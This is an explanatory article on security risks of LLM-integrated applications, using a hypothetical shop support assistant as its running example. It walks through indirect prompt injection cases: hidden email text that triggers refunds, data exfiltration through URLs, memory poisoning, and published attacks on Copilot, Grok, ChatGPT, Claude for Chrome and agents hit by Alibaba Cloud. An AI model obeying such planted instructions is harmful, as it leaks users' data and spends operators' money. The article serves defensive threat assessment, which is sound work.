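# Security risks of LLM-integrated applications: hostile instructions, misuse, model copying and censorship

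## How a language model is built into a product, and who may attack it

An LLM-integrated application is a software product that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and acts on the reply. Examples include customer-service chatbots, email assistants, coding tools and search engines that summarise web pages. *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of the threats by Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), counts the user interface, the databases and the code that processes input and output as parts of the application, along with the model. The operator, which builds and runs the application, usually shares responsibility with the supplier, which trains the model or serves it to the operator.

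The security risks come largely from how these parts are combined. Strangers can hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Users can get the model to do things the operator forbids, or use it to defraud other people. Rivals can copy the model by asking it enough questions, and a supplier can train it to avoid certain subjects. For example, the support assistant of a hypothetical online shop faces all of these risks. It answers customers in a chat window, reads emails and web pages, looks up orders and issues refunds.

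### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows this kind of request through eight stages, in which a program called the client does most of the work. The client is ordinary code that takes the customer's message and fetches the list of tools. Tools are functions that the application lets the model call, such as the order lookup and the refund. Each comes with a written description of what it does and what input it needs.

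The client then joins everything into one text. The operator's instructions (the system prompt) usually come first, followed by the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new message. The client may also add passages found by searching the shop's returns policy, or notes from an earlier session. The customer sees only her own message and the final answer. Engineers call the rest the hidden context. The model receives the whole text as a single sequence of tokens, which are units about as long as a short word, and generates its reply by predicting one token at a time.

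The model's reply is often a request for a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of the order lookup and an order number. The model cannot look anything up itself, so the client reads the request, queries the shop's database and sends the sequence back with the result added. This loop can run several times before the client has an answer to display, for example to find the order, open the courier's tracking page and issue the refund. A model that chooses and makes a series of tool calls in this way is called an agent. By the end, the sequence contains text from the shop, the customer and the courier's website, and the client has issued a refund at the model's request.

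### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

SQL injection is a similar, older problem. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command written in SQL, the visitor can write part of the command. Parameterized queries reliably prevent this. The programmer writes `select * from orders where email = ?` and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database only compares the text with the email column and doesn't treat it as part of the command.

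The programmer Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers build prompts by the same kind of pasting. Willison hoped for the same cure, a model interface with one slot for instructions and others for data, but by April 2023 judged it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the current architecture. The difficulty is that a language model has no separate step for determining what the command is. In December 2025 David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that "there is only ever 'next token'". When a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line calling for approval, the model bases its prediction on both the request and the hidden line.

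Suppliers mark the sequence by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that assign it a role, such as system, user or tool. They train the model to give system text priority over user text and to treat tool output as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect the model's internal representation of the text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when an agent reads a command on a web page. In four models the style of the messages had more effect than the tags, and the probe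 still assigned 76% to 88% probability to "user" and never more than 20% to "tool".

The probe's reading also predicted whether an attack would succeed. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file while it summarised a web page, using the same command each time but changing the wording around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command registered as least user-like and 70% where it registered as most user-like. Probing needs access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ.

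Models do not obey every stray command. In another of the researchers' tests, plain hidden commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on which 26% succeeded. The researchers attribute this resistance to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks. That helps little against unfamiliar ones, whereas parameterised database queries stop both familiar and unfamiliar SQL injection attacks.

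Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model's architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the embeddings of data tokens (the vectors of numbers that represent them) and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The application's code would decide which tokens to rotate, so attackers could not change the marking through what they write. This is an advantage over tags whose effect a writer can imitate by style. But the model still has to learn from training how to treat rotated tokens, so although the marking is reliable, the model will only probably respond to it as intended.

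David C therefore prefers to compare the model with a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the operator has to plan for attacks that succeed.

### The trust boundaries of the support assistant

A trust boundary is a point in a system where text or control passes between parties the operator trusts to different degrees. The shop's assistant has one between the customer and the prompt. The shop may have checked who the customer is, and can let her see her own orders, but it has no reason to believe what she writes about them. Another boundary separates the assistant from everything it reads from outside, since anyone can email the support address or publish a web page. The order database belongs to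 the shop, but its records contain delivery notes and gift messages that customers typed, which deserve no more trust than an email.

The boundary between the model's reply and the code that acts on it is the easiest to miss. Once a stranger's text is in the sequence, the stranger may control the reply. Willison's working rule, from June 2025, is to assume that anyone who can sneak text into the prompt has complete control over what happens next, including tool calls. This overstates how often attacks succeed, as the test results above show, but it is the right assumption for drawing the boundary because the attacker can try many times and may need only one success. A refund call from the model therefore deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in the sequence, and limits in the refund tool's own code matter more than any instruction in the prompt.

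Another boundary lies between the shop and its supplier. If the supplier hosts the model, every request sends the customer's words and the hidden context to the supplier's machines. Wherever the model runs, the supplier's training has shaped what it will discuss.

### Who may do harm, and how

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attackers by their access. At one end is a user who can send prompts and see the answers but does not know the hidden context. At the other is an insider with access to logs and settings, and between them come people who tamper with training data or software packages. An assessor of a particular product also needs to know what each party wants. For the shop's assistant the main parties look like this:

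| Party | What it can reach | What it may want |
|---|---|---|
| User | The chat window, as often as the shop allows, and every answer | An undeserved refund, other customers' data, free use of the model, help with a fraud |
| Outside author of content | Any email or web page that the assistant reads, usually without sight of the answers | Customer records, a refund, a false answer to someone else's question |
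| Competitor | The same chat window, through large numbers of automated queries | A copy of the model or of its behaviour |
| Supplier | The model's training and, if it hosts the model, every request | Answers that suit its own interests or keep it out of legal trouble |
| State | The supplier, through law or pressure, and the open web | Silence or a slanted account on some subjects, information about particular people |

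Five kinds of threat follow. One comes from outside authors, who attack through the application's logic. Many of them have no account with the shop, so they depend on the assistant to fetch their text and on its tools to carry out the instructions in it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to deliver this text. An attacker can promote a web page in search results, send an email to a mailbox that a model processes, hide the text in an image, or get a user to copy and paste it without noticing.

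Users attack openly, and the operator and its other customers bear the loss. Besides refunds, users may seek private data or the hidden context, or try to run up the computing bill, which grows with every token. Misuse against outsiders is a separate category because the victims may never have dealt with the shop. For example, a user might get the assistant to write fraudulent letters to them, and the shop might learn of the letters only when somebody complains.

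Model extraction means using a model's interface to recover its parameters or reproduce its behaviour. A competitor needs only an account to do this. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives three motives. A copy saves the attacker the charge for each query, it can leak information about the private data used to train the original, and if the original screens for spam or fraud, it shows the attacker how to evade detection. In the shop's case, the supplier owns the model and may bear the loss, even though the queries came through the shop's chat window.

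Censorship differs from the rest in that nobody has to break in. The supplier acts with full authority, perhaps under a state's orders, and may have finished before the shop signs a contract. A list of attack techniques can easily leave it out. Zhang and colleagues tabulate fourteen categories of threat, from prompt injection to model drift, and deliberate suppression by the supplier is not among them. (An outsider can get a similar effect with planted text that makes a model hide a source, but that is an attack through the application's logic.)

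A real attacker may take on more than one of these roles. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang outline an attack in which someone starts as an ordinary user, plants instructions on a public web page, waits for the application to retrieve them, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access. An assessor who checks each role separately could miss this kind of attack.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

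Writers often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, as Moia and colleagues note, and Willison (2024) objected that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection works by joining untrusted input to the application developer's trusted prompt. The injection is direct if the user types the hostile text and indirect if the text arrives in content that the application reads. Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the model's own safety filters so that it produces what its supplier trained it to refuse.

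An email to the shop might contain a hidden instruction to refund an order that the sender never paid for. The supplier's training to refuse harmful requests gives little protection here, because the model issues refunds every day and they break no safety rule. If a customer instead persuades the assistant to explain how to make a poison, the customer has defeated that training, and the same words might have worked on the model outside the shop's application.

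Two widely used catalogues define prompt injection more broadly and count jailbreaking as a form of it, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, an article by the security vendor Pillar Security. They are the 2025 risk list from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. This has some logic, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. They also overlap in practice, for instance when a user overrides the shop's instructions to get forbidden content. The narrower usage is still more helpful to an assessor because it shows who can address the problem. The operator decides which texts to join and what the output may trigger, while the supplier trains the refusals. Pillar Security adds that product pages advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks it covers, so a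 buyer has to ask.

### A short history

Model extraction is older than LLM chatbots. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied models on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using targets they had trained in their own accounts. The services returned a confidence value with each answer. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, each value yields one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for the *d* + 1 parameters of a model with *d* inputs. In four case studies, between 650 and 4,013 queries produced copies that matched the originals on every input tested. In May 2022 the security company Preamble told OpenAI that language models were vulnerable to hostile instructions. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation. The user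 was the attacker in those examples, but in 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that it could be someone else, and called this indirect prompt injection. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on a mock assistant that, much like later agents, had search, email, an address book and a memory. Planted text steered both, and in Bing Chat it got past filters that stopped the same kind of prompt in the chat window. On GitHub's code-completion tool, planted text was much less effective once the researchers embedded it in a larger program. They listed six kinds of possible harm: gathering private information, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, the spread of malware (including instructions that copy themselves from mailbox to mailbox), manipulated content, and loss of availability. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still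 first on OWASP's list for 2026.

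## Drawing up and ranking the list of risks

Starting from the trust boundaries and parties, the assessor of the shop's assistant can write one line for each way a party could cause a loss. A useful line names the party, the route, the result and who bears the loss. For example, a stranger emails the support address, the assistant follows a hidden instruction in the email and issues a refund, and the shop loses the money. "Prompt injection" alone is too vague to rank, because the same technique might produce a rude answer or empty the customer database.

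Three questions from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by the security vendor Mend.io, help identify risks for the list: can a component call tools, does it keep anything from one session to the next, and what can it write to? The shop's assistant calls a refund tool, may keep notes between sessions, and writes to the order system. The notes are easy to overlook, but an instruction that gets into them can affect every later conversation that draws on them.

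OWASP's 2026 list includes a diagram that can help operators decide which risks to address first. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes it as having entry points on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and the final harms at the centre. Attackers work inwards from the entry points, while defenders start from the harms and work outwards. Eric concludes that no order of repair is right for every product, because each operator must first decide which harm it most needs to prevent.

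### What the evidence can show

Expert votes can cover attacks that no victim has made public. But the votes go to risks that are getting attention, so they can miss a common but dull failure, and some of the voters may sell defences. Incident records cover events that happened, but only those that somebody noticed and had a reason to report. They rarely give the number of attempts, so a low count may mean few attacks, good defences or poor reporting.

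Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works under known conditions. Ye and colleagues' success rates for a single command varied widely, which shows how much any one figure depends on the test. Laboratory tests also do not measure how many people are trying the attack on real products.

Suppliers' telemetry, the logs and alerts from their own services, could help with that, because a supplier sees failed attempts across many customers. But a supplier sees only the attacks its detectors recognise, and it chooses what to publish. It also can't tell whether a refund was undeserved, so the shop needs its own accounts to check that.

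### OWASP's list for 2026

OWASP (2026) released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* at the start of August. An assessor should check which edition a report or product page uses, as Eric found OWASP's own landing page still presenting the 2025 list as the latest on 12 August. The entries are:

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including instructions hidden in images, audio or video |
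| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or credentials |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models, add-on weights, datasets or software packages from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted training or search data, which can plant a hidden trigger |
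| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use of the model, leading to outages, large bills or copying |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong or unsupported output that a person or program believes and acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Disclosure of the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text (formerly "system prompt leakage") |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Faults in the search layer that finds documents for the model, such as returning another customer's files |
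| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing the model's output unchecked to a browser, database or command line |

The list's ten entries do not match the five kinds of threat to the shop's assistant. Model copying comes under unbounded consumption. Fraud against outsiders has no entry of its own, and a supplier's deliberate suppression of a subject has none either, although the definition of misinformation includes incomplete answers. An assessor who checked only the ten entries could miss the fraud and the suppression.

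Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Its classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them (86%), according to ReversingLabs, a software-security company whose article draws on an interview with the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The practitioners' vote counts for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They intended the incidents to move an entry by a tier where they differed widely from the vote.

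Two invented risks show what these weights do. The first scores 1.0 in the vote and 0.1 in the incidents, and the second scores 0.6 and 1.0:

- First risk: 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775
- Second risk: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.70

The first risk stays ahead although its incident score is only a tenth of the other's. The order would reverse if the vote counted for less than about 69%, so a modest change in the weights can change the ranking. With weights of 75% and 25%, however, a risk that leads the vote by more than a third of the scale ranks higher whatever the incident scores are. This example illustrates the weights and is not OWASP's own calculation.

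Excessive agency has climbed three places since 2025, a rise that both the vote and the incidents support. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text. It interprets the climb as a sign that a danger already described has begun to appear in practice as more products use agents. Unbounded consumption climbed the most, four places, which Mend.io attributes to the voters. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, an engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, warns against reading this as progress, since an entry also falls when others become more urgent.

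### Why so few recorded injections?

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

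This is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found that most of the models they tested resisted plain, familiar commands, and a failed attack leaves nothing for a database to record. But one could use the same argument to explain away a low count for any risk that people take seriously. It is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, successful attacks should be getting more common, and something other than defence must explain why so few are recorded.

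The databases may be part of the reason. A vulnerability database is designed for software flaws, typically faults in a named product that its maker can fix. If a planted email hijacks one session of the shop's assistant, there may be no faulty version to list and no patch to issue. The shop might notice only an odd refund, and even if it worked out the cause, it would have little reason to publish it. The AI-harm database could accept such a case, but someone would still have to notice and report it.

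New reporting laws may not close this gap. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems...* that the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A shop that gave a sound product too much access could fall outside the act.

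Classification could also lower the count. NTTデータ先端技術 quotes an OWASP example in which text planted in a support ticket makes a model use its elevated credentials to dump a database. This counts as prompt injection because of how the attack arrives, excessive agency because of the model's permissions, and sensitive information disclosure because of the result. A classifier limited to one label might well choose disclosure, since that is what a victim reports. The categories have overlapped before. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang argued that the 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses could be split among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain.

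Injection may also still be rare outside laboratories, and the voters may overrate it. The incident count can't show which explanation is right, but other evidence could. If defences are keeping the count low, suppliers' logs should contain many blocked attempts, whereas if injection is rare, they should contain few attempts of any kind. If classification explains the low count, sorting the same 6,639 incidents by route instead of result should move injection up the list. And if the databases are missing hijacked sessions, companies that investigate breaches should know of many cases that never became public.

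Until somebody makes these comparisons, the low count is weak evidence either way. Invicti sells security testing, and its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes too far in saying that low counts "mean the defenses are working". It is safer for the shop to rank injection by the harm it could do there, because the assistant reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds regardless of what other companies report.

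### Wrong answers without an attacker

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

Invicti thinks practitioners judge the risk by how people used language models in the past, when a wrong answer stayed in the chat window and a person could doubt it. Now the answer may go straight into a tool call. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. Mend.io offers a different reason, that security staff think about attackers and many of these failures don't involve one.

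Both may be true, but the record could also overstate the problem. Anyone can recognise and report an invented legal citation or a false product claim, while a data leak may go unnoticed. OWASP's definition also takes in more incidents than a narrower one would, because it covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that is credible enough to influence a decision. Counting incidents gives a trivial error the same weight as a ruinous one. The record is therefore good evidence that wrong answers are common, but much weaker evidence that they do more harm than leaks or fraud.

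The shop's assistant could easily make such an error, for example by telling a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30. This can happen without an attack, even if the limits on the refund tool are working perfectly. The shop must then either honour the answer or disappoint a customer who relied on it. OWASP advises basing answers on current, authoritative sources and checking claims before acting on them. Here, the code could look up the return period in the shop's records and refuse a refund outside it, regardless of the model's output.

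### Do standard vulnerability scores fit?

Security teams often rank ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. One part of the score estimates how easy the flaw is to exploit. In version 3.1 the formula for this part is:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV, the attack vector, is 0.85 for an attack over a network. AC, the attack complexity, is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. PR, the privileges required, is 0.85 if the attacker needs none and normally 0.62 if they need an ordinary account. UI, user interaction, is 0.85 if nobody besides the attacker has to do anything and 0.62 if somebody does.

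Three possible attacks on the shop all work over the network and have low complexity. A hidden instruction in an email that the assistant reads automatically scores 3.9, the maximum. Typing the instruction as a logged-in customer scores 2.8 because the attack requires an account. Planting it on a web page that the assistant opens only when a customer asks about the page also scores 2.8, because the attack depends on the customer's request. The formula gives these last two the same score although the shop knows one attacker and the other is anonymous. It also leaves out the success rate, so an attack that rarely works and one that usually does can differ in score only if the assessor rates the complexity of one as high and the other as low.

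The rest of the CVSS base score measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. A fraudulent letter that a user has the assistant write may damage none of these, because it harms the person who receives it.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, scored 56 published attacks with CVSS and three other systems (DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC). The attacks fell into seven groups of eight, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction. Scores varied little between attacks, so the systems were poor at separating serious attacks from minor ones. Factors with a few fixed values, like those in CVSS, separated the attacks least well, and more general factors did better.

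The scoring method weakens the result somewhat. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity scored the attacks, and the researchers reviewed their reasoning. Averaging the three scores and rounding can itself flatten differences. When the researchers tested the method on older software flaws, the scores mostly agreed with human ones, but those human scores were public and the models may have seen them in training. Even so, the formula gives an independent reason to expect the scores to bunch together, because most attacks on language models arrive over a network and need few privileges, so they share most of the values used in the formula.

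*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) responds to the 2024 study by arguing that CVSS scores can be informative when they describe a whole path to an attacker's goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi apply their framework to a healthcare assistant. They draw a tree for each of three goals, such as leaking patient records, and divide every path into preconditions, execution and impact. An "or" joins alternative steps, an "and" joins steps that are all necessary, and a sequential "and" joins necessary steps that must happen in order. They give the individual steps CVSS exploitability scores, combine these along the path, and judge the impact once, at the goal.

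For the shop, one goal of an attacker would be an undeserved refund. The precondition is that hostile text reaches the assistant through an email, a web page or the chat window. In the execution step, the model follows the text and requests the refund. The impact is the money lost. The shop can defend itself at each point by keeping unknown senders' emails away from the assistant, filtering what it reads, or capping refunds in the tool's code. The tree also shows that a filter on emails leaves the web page and chat routes open, while the cap applies to all three.

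In the healthcare case, ordinary hacking, attacks on the model and hostile prompts often came together in a few main paths with shared weak points, where one control could interrupt several attacks. Knowing these points helps in deciding where to spend money. But some steps have no matching flaw in public databases, and for those Nagaraja and Bahsi fill in the CVSS values from stated assumptions. Those values are still expert judgement, even when added up along a path. OWASP has its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, one of nine outside frameworks and taxonomies to which the 2026 list maps its entries. For a product like the shop's, drawing the paths probably matters more than the choice of score.

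### Ranking the support assistant's risks

The simplest way to rank the risks is to multiply the expected number of events a year by the loss from each. Suppose the shop expects 600 wrong answers a year at £20 each, 100 undeserved refunds at £60 each, and a 1 in 50 chance of a leak of customer records that would cost £1 million. The expected losses are £12,000, £6,000 and £20,000, so the leak ranks first. If the chance of a leak is really 1 in 200, its expected loss falls to £5,000 and it ranks last. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to tell whether it is 1 in 50 or 1 in 200.

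The shop should therefore also consider which losses it could survive. It can absorb a year of wrong answers, but one leak might close the business, which is a good reason to rank the leak first under either estimate. Undeserved refunds belong above wrong answers despite their lower figure, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it all weekend, whereas honest errors about returns mostly happen one at a time. Without a cap, 100 undeserved refunds could become several thousand.

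The resulting order is a judgement about a hypothetical shop that has not yet added any defences:

| Rank | Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted text gets customer records sent out | Moderate, since anyone can email the shop and one success may be enough | Very large | Customers, then the shop |
| 2 | Planted text or a customer obtains undeserved refunds | High, because it pays | Small each time, large if repeated | The shop |
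| 3 | Wrong answers about orders, prices or returns | Very high, with no attacker needed | Usually small | The customer, or the shop if it honours the answer |
| 4 | A user has the assistant write fraudulent letters | Moderate, since other tools can do the same | Large for each victim | Outsiders |
| 5 | Somebody tampers with the model or a software package | Low | Very large | Customers and the shop |
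| 6 | A user runs up the computing bill | Moderate | Large unless the shop sets a limit | The shop |
| 7 | A user extracts the hidden context | High | Small unless it contains passwords | The shop |
| 8 | A competitor copies the model | Low through one shop's chat window | Possibly large | The supplier |
| 9 | The supplier has suppressed or slanted some answers | Depends on the supplier | Small for a shop that sells kettles | Customers, who may never find out |

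The last column can change the order. If the shop counted only its own money, fraudulent letters would rank near the bottom, because the victims are strangers and may never learn which product generated the letter. An assessor should rank by total loss, then mark the risks that fall mostly on others, since the operator has the least reason to pay to prevent those.

The ranking depends on the product. For a service that summarises the news, suppressed answers might come first, and refunds would not appear. The shop's list would also change if the assistant could look up only the orders of the customer in the chat. A planted email could then expose very few records, so the leak might rank below refunds even if the model stayed the same.

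## Testing for hostile instructions in the content a product reads

The top two risks on the shop's list, leaked customer records and undeserved refunds, can both start with a stranger's email. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. An assessor can test for it before launch because it involves several steps, most of which leave a trace in the logs.

### From a planted email to a refund

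Suppose an attacker emails the support address about a late parcel. The attacker adds an instruction below the complaint, in white text on a white background, to refund an order nobody paid for. Nothing happens until the client fetches the email for the model, perhaps because the assistant sorts the inbox every morning. An employee who opened the email would see only the complaint, but the model also receives the instruction.

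If the model follows the instruction, it requests a refund for the attacker's order. The client can't distinguish this request from one prompted by an honest customer, so it runs the tool. The assistant may also answer the complaint correctly, and then nobody has a reason to investigate.

An attacker can steal data even if the application has no tool for sending messages. A web address can carry extra text at its end, and the server that receives the request can record it. If the model writes a customer's details into an address on the attacker's server and the application opens that address, the attacker receives the details. An assessor should therefore list every feature that loads an address, including the display of pictures in the chat window.

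### Email, web pages, images and memory

Email is the easiest channel for an attacker, who needs only the support address. A web page takes more work, because the assistant has to open it, but one page can reach many applications. Both can contain text that people do not see. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment in a page's HTML code, which the browser does not display but an agent that reads the code receives. Employees who checked the page by eye would miss the comment, but software that scans the code could find it.

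Customers also send photographs of broken kettles, and a model that reads images may detect writing too faint for a person to notice. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks, three of which describe hiding instructions in the model's visual input. A filter that searches only the text of an email would miss these instructions, so images need their own tests.

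A hostile instruction in an assistant's saved notes can keep working after someone deletes the email it came from. The application may also treat the instruction as more reliable in its own memory than in a stranger's message. Security researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning.

Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The attacker's document looked like an ordinary text about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised it at the user's request, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Answering either yes or no caused Copilot to save a malicious instruction, which influenced later conversations, including answers that contained the user's secrets. The user did nothing careless, and a test that ended with the summary would have missed the attack.

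Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows how planted text made ChatGPT leak recent conversations through a link. Stored memories could be leaked the same way. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven ChatGPT flaws and attack techniques, some of which let an attack persist from one session to the next.

The shop's simplest precaution is to stop the assistant from saving notes while a stranger's text is in the sequence. If the shop needs such notes, it should record which email or page each one came from, so that it can find and delete every note that a hostile source produced.

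### Cases from 2026

Most published cases are demonstrations by researchers. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI described an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok. The user only had to ask Grok to summarize a web page that the attacker had prepared. Smith, in *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, reports that Grok then opened an outside address containing the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts. The prompts came from the current conversation, so the leak was narrower than the title might suggest. According to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), the attack still worked on 20 August, although xAI had known about it since June. Earlier that week, other researchers had described how to get Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out a password from a user's inbox.

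Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four published attacks on agents within about ten days in July, ranging from poisoned memory to a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The security firm Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, which waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, did not check that the click was real. Any other extension in the browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode.

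The fake click exploits a faulty check in ordinary code. It does not depend on the model mistaking data for an instruction, which Constantin sees as the flaw behind all four attacks. A test that only plants text would miss the faulty check, so the shop also needs a conventional review of the code that starts the assistant's tasks.

In December 2026 a developer found that the command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, was returning instructions written for AI agents in place of normal answers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent was asked to send back the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and its own task, instructions and tools.

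Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts and promised to stop. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The developer could also get the prompt with a single request, which does not fit the company's explanation. An agent can receive hostile instructions even from a supplier that its operator pays and trusts. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped here, because the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain.

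There is also evidence from outside laboratories that criminals are turning to prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against agents.

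These reports are some evidence that people other than researchers attempt injection. They do not measure how common it is, because agents may have visited a hostile page thousands of times or not at all.

### What public benchmarks leave out

A good score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that anyone can run, may not be a substitute for testing the product. Wang and colleagues examined five benchmarks and found that in all of them the user's request fully determines what the agent should do, so the agent never has to decide its next step from something it reads. A defence can therefore get an excellent score by making the agent ignore everything it reads.

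Real products can't work that way. Coding agents, for example, are supposed to follow a project file called AGENTS.md. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, describes how a hostile version of this file misled agents. The operator cannot tell the agent to ignore the file, because legitimate projects depend on it. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 34 could not support tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads.

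A large benchmark can still be narrow. Chang and colleagues classified attacks by nine two-way distinctions, such as visible or hidden, one-off or stored in memory, and immediate or waiting for a condition. They applied these distinctions to nine benchmarks. One of them, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, all in just four scenarios.

The nine distinctions form 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 combinations in total. Together, the nine benchmarks missed 19 of these (13%). Fifteen of the missed combinations were among the 36 that pair two less common properties, such as an attack that is both hidden and stored in memory.

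Chang and colleagues then showed that these gaps can cause a benchmark to miss real weaknesses. They ran 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model from 2026, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then used another model to rewrite each case so that the planted instruction stayed on the user's subject, applied only under a condition, and changed the content of an answer or tool call without adding an action. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded.

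Forty cases are too few for a precise rate, and the researchers had chosen Luna partly because it did perfectly on the originals. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a perfect benchmark score as proof of safety. An attack on the shop could easily have all three properties. For instance, planted text might change the return period that the assistant quotes whenever a customer asks about kettles.

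### A test for the support assistant

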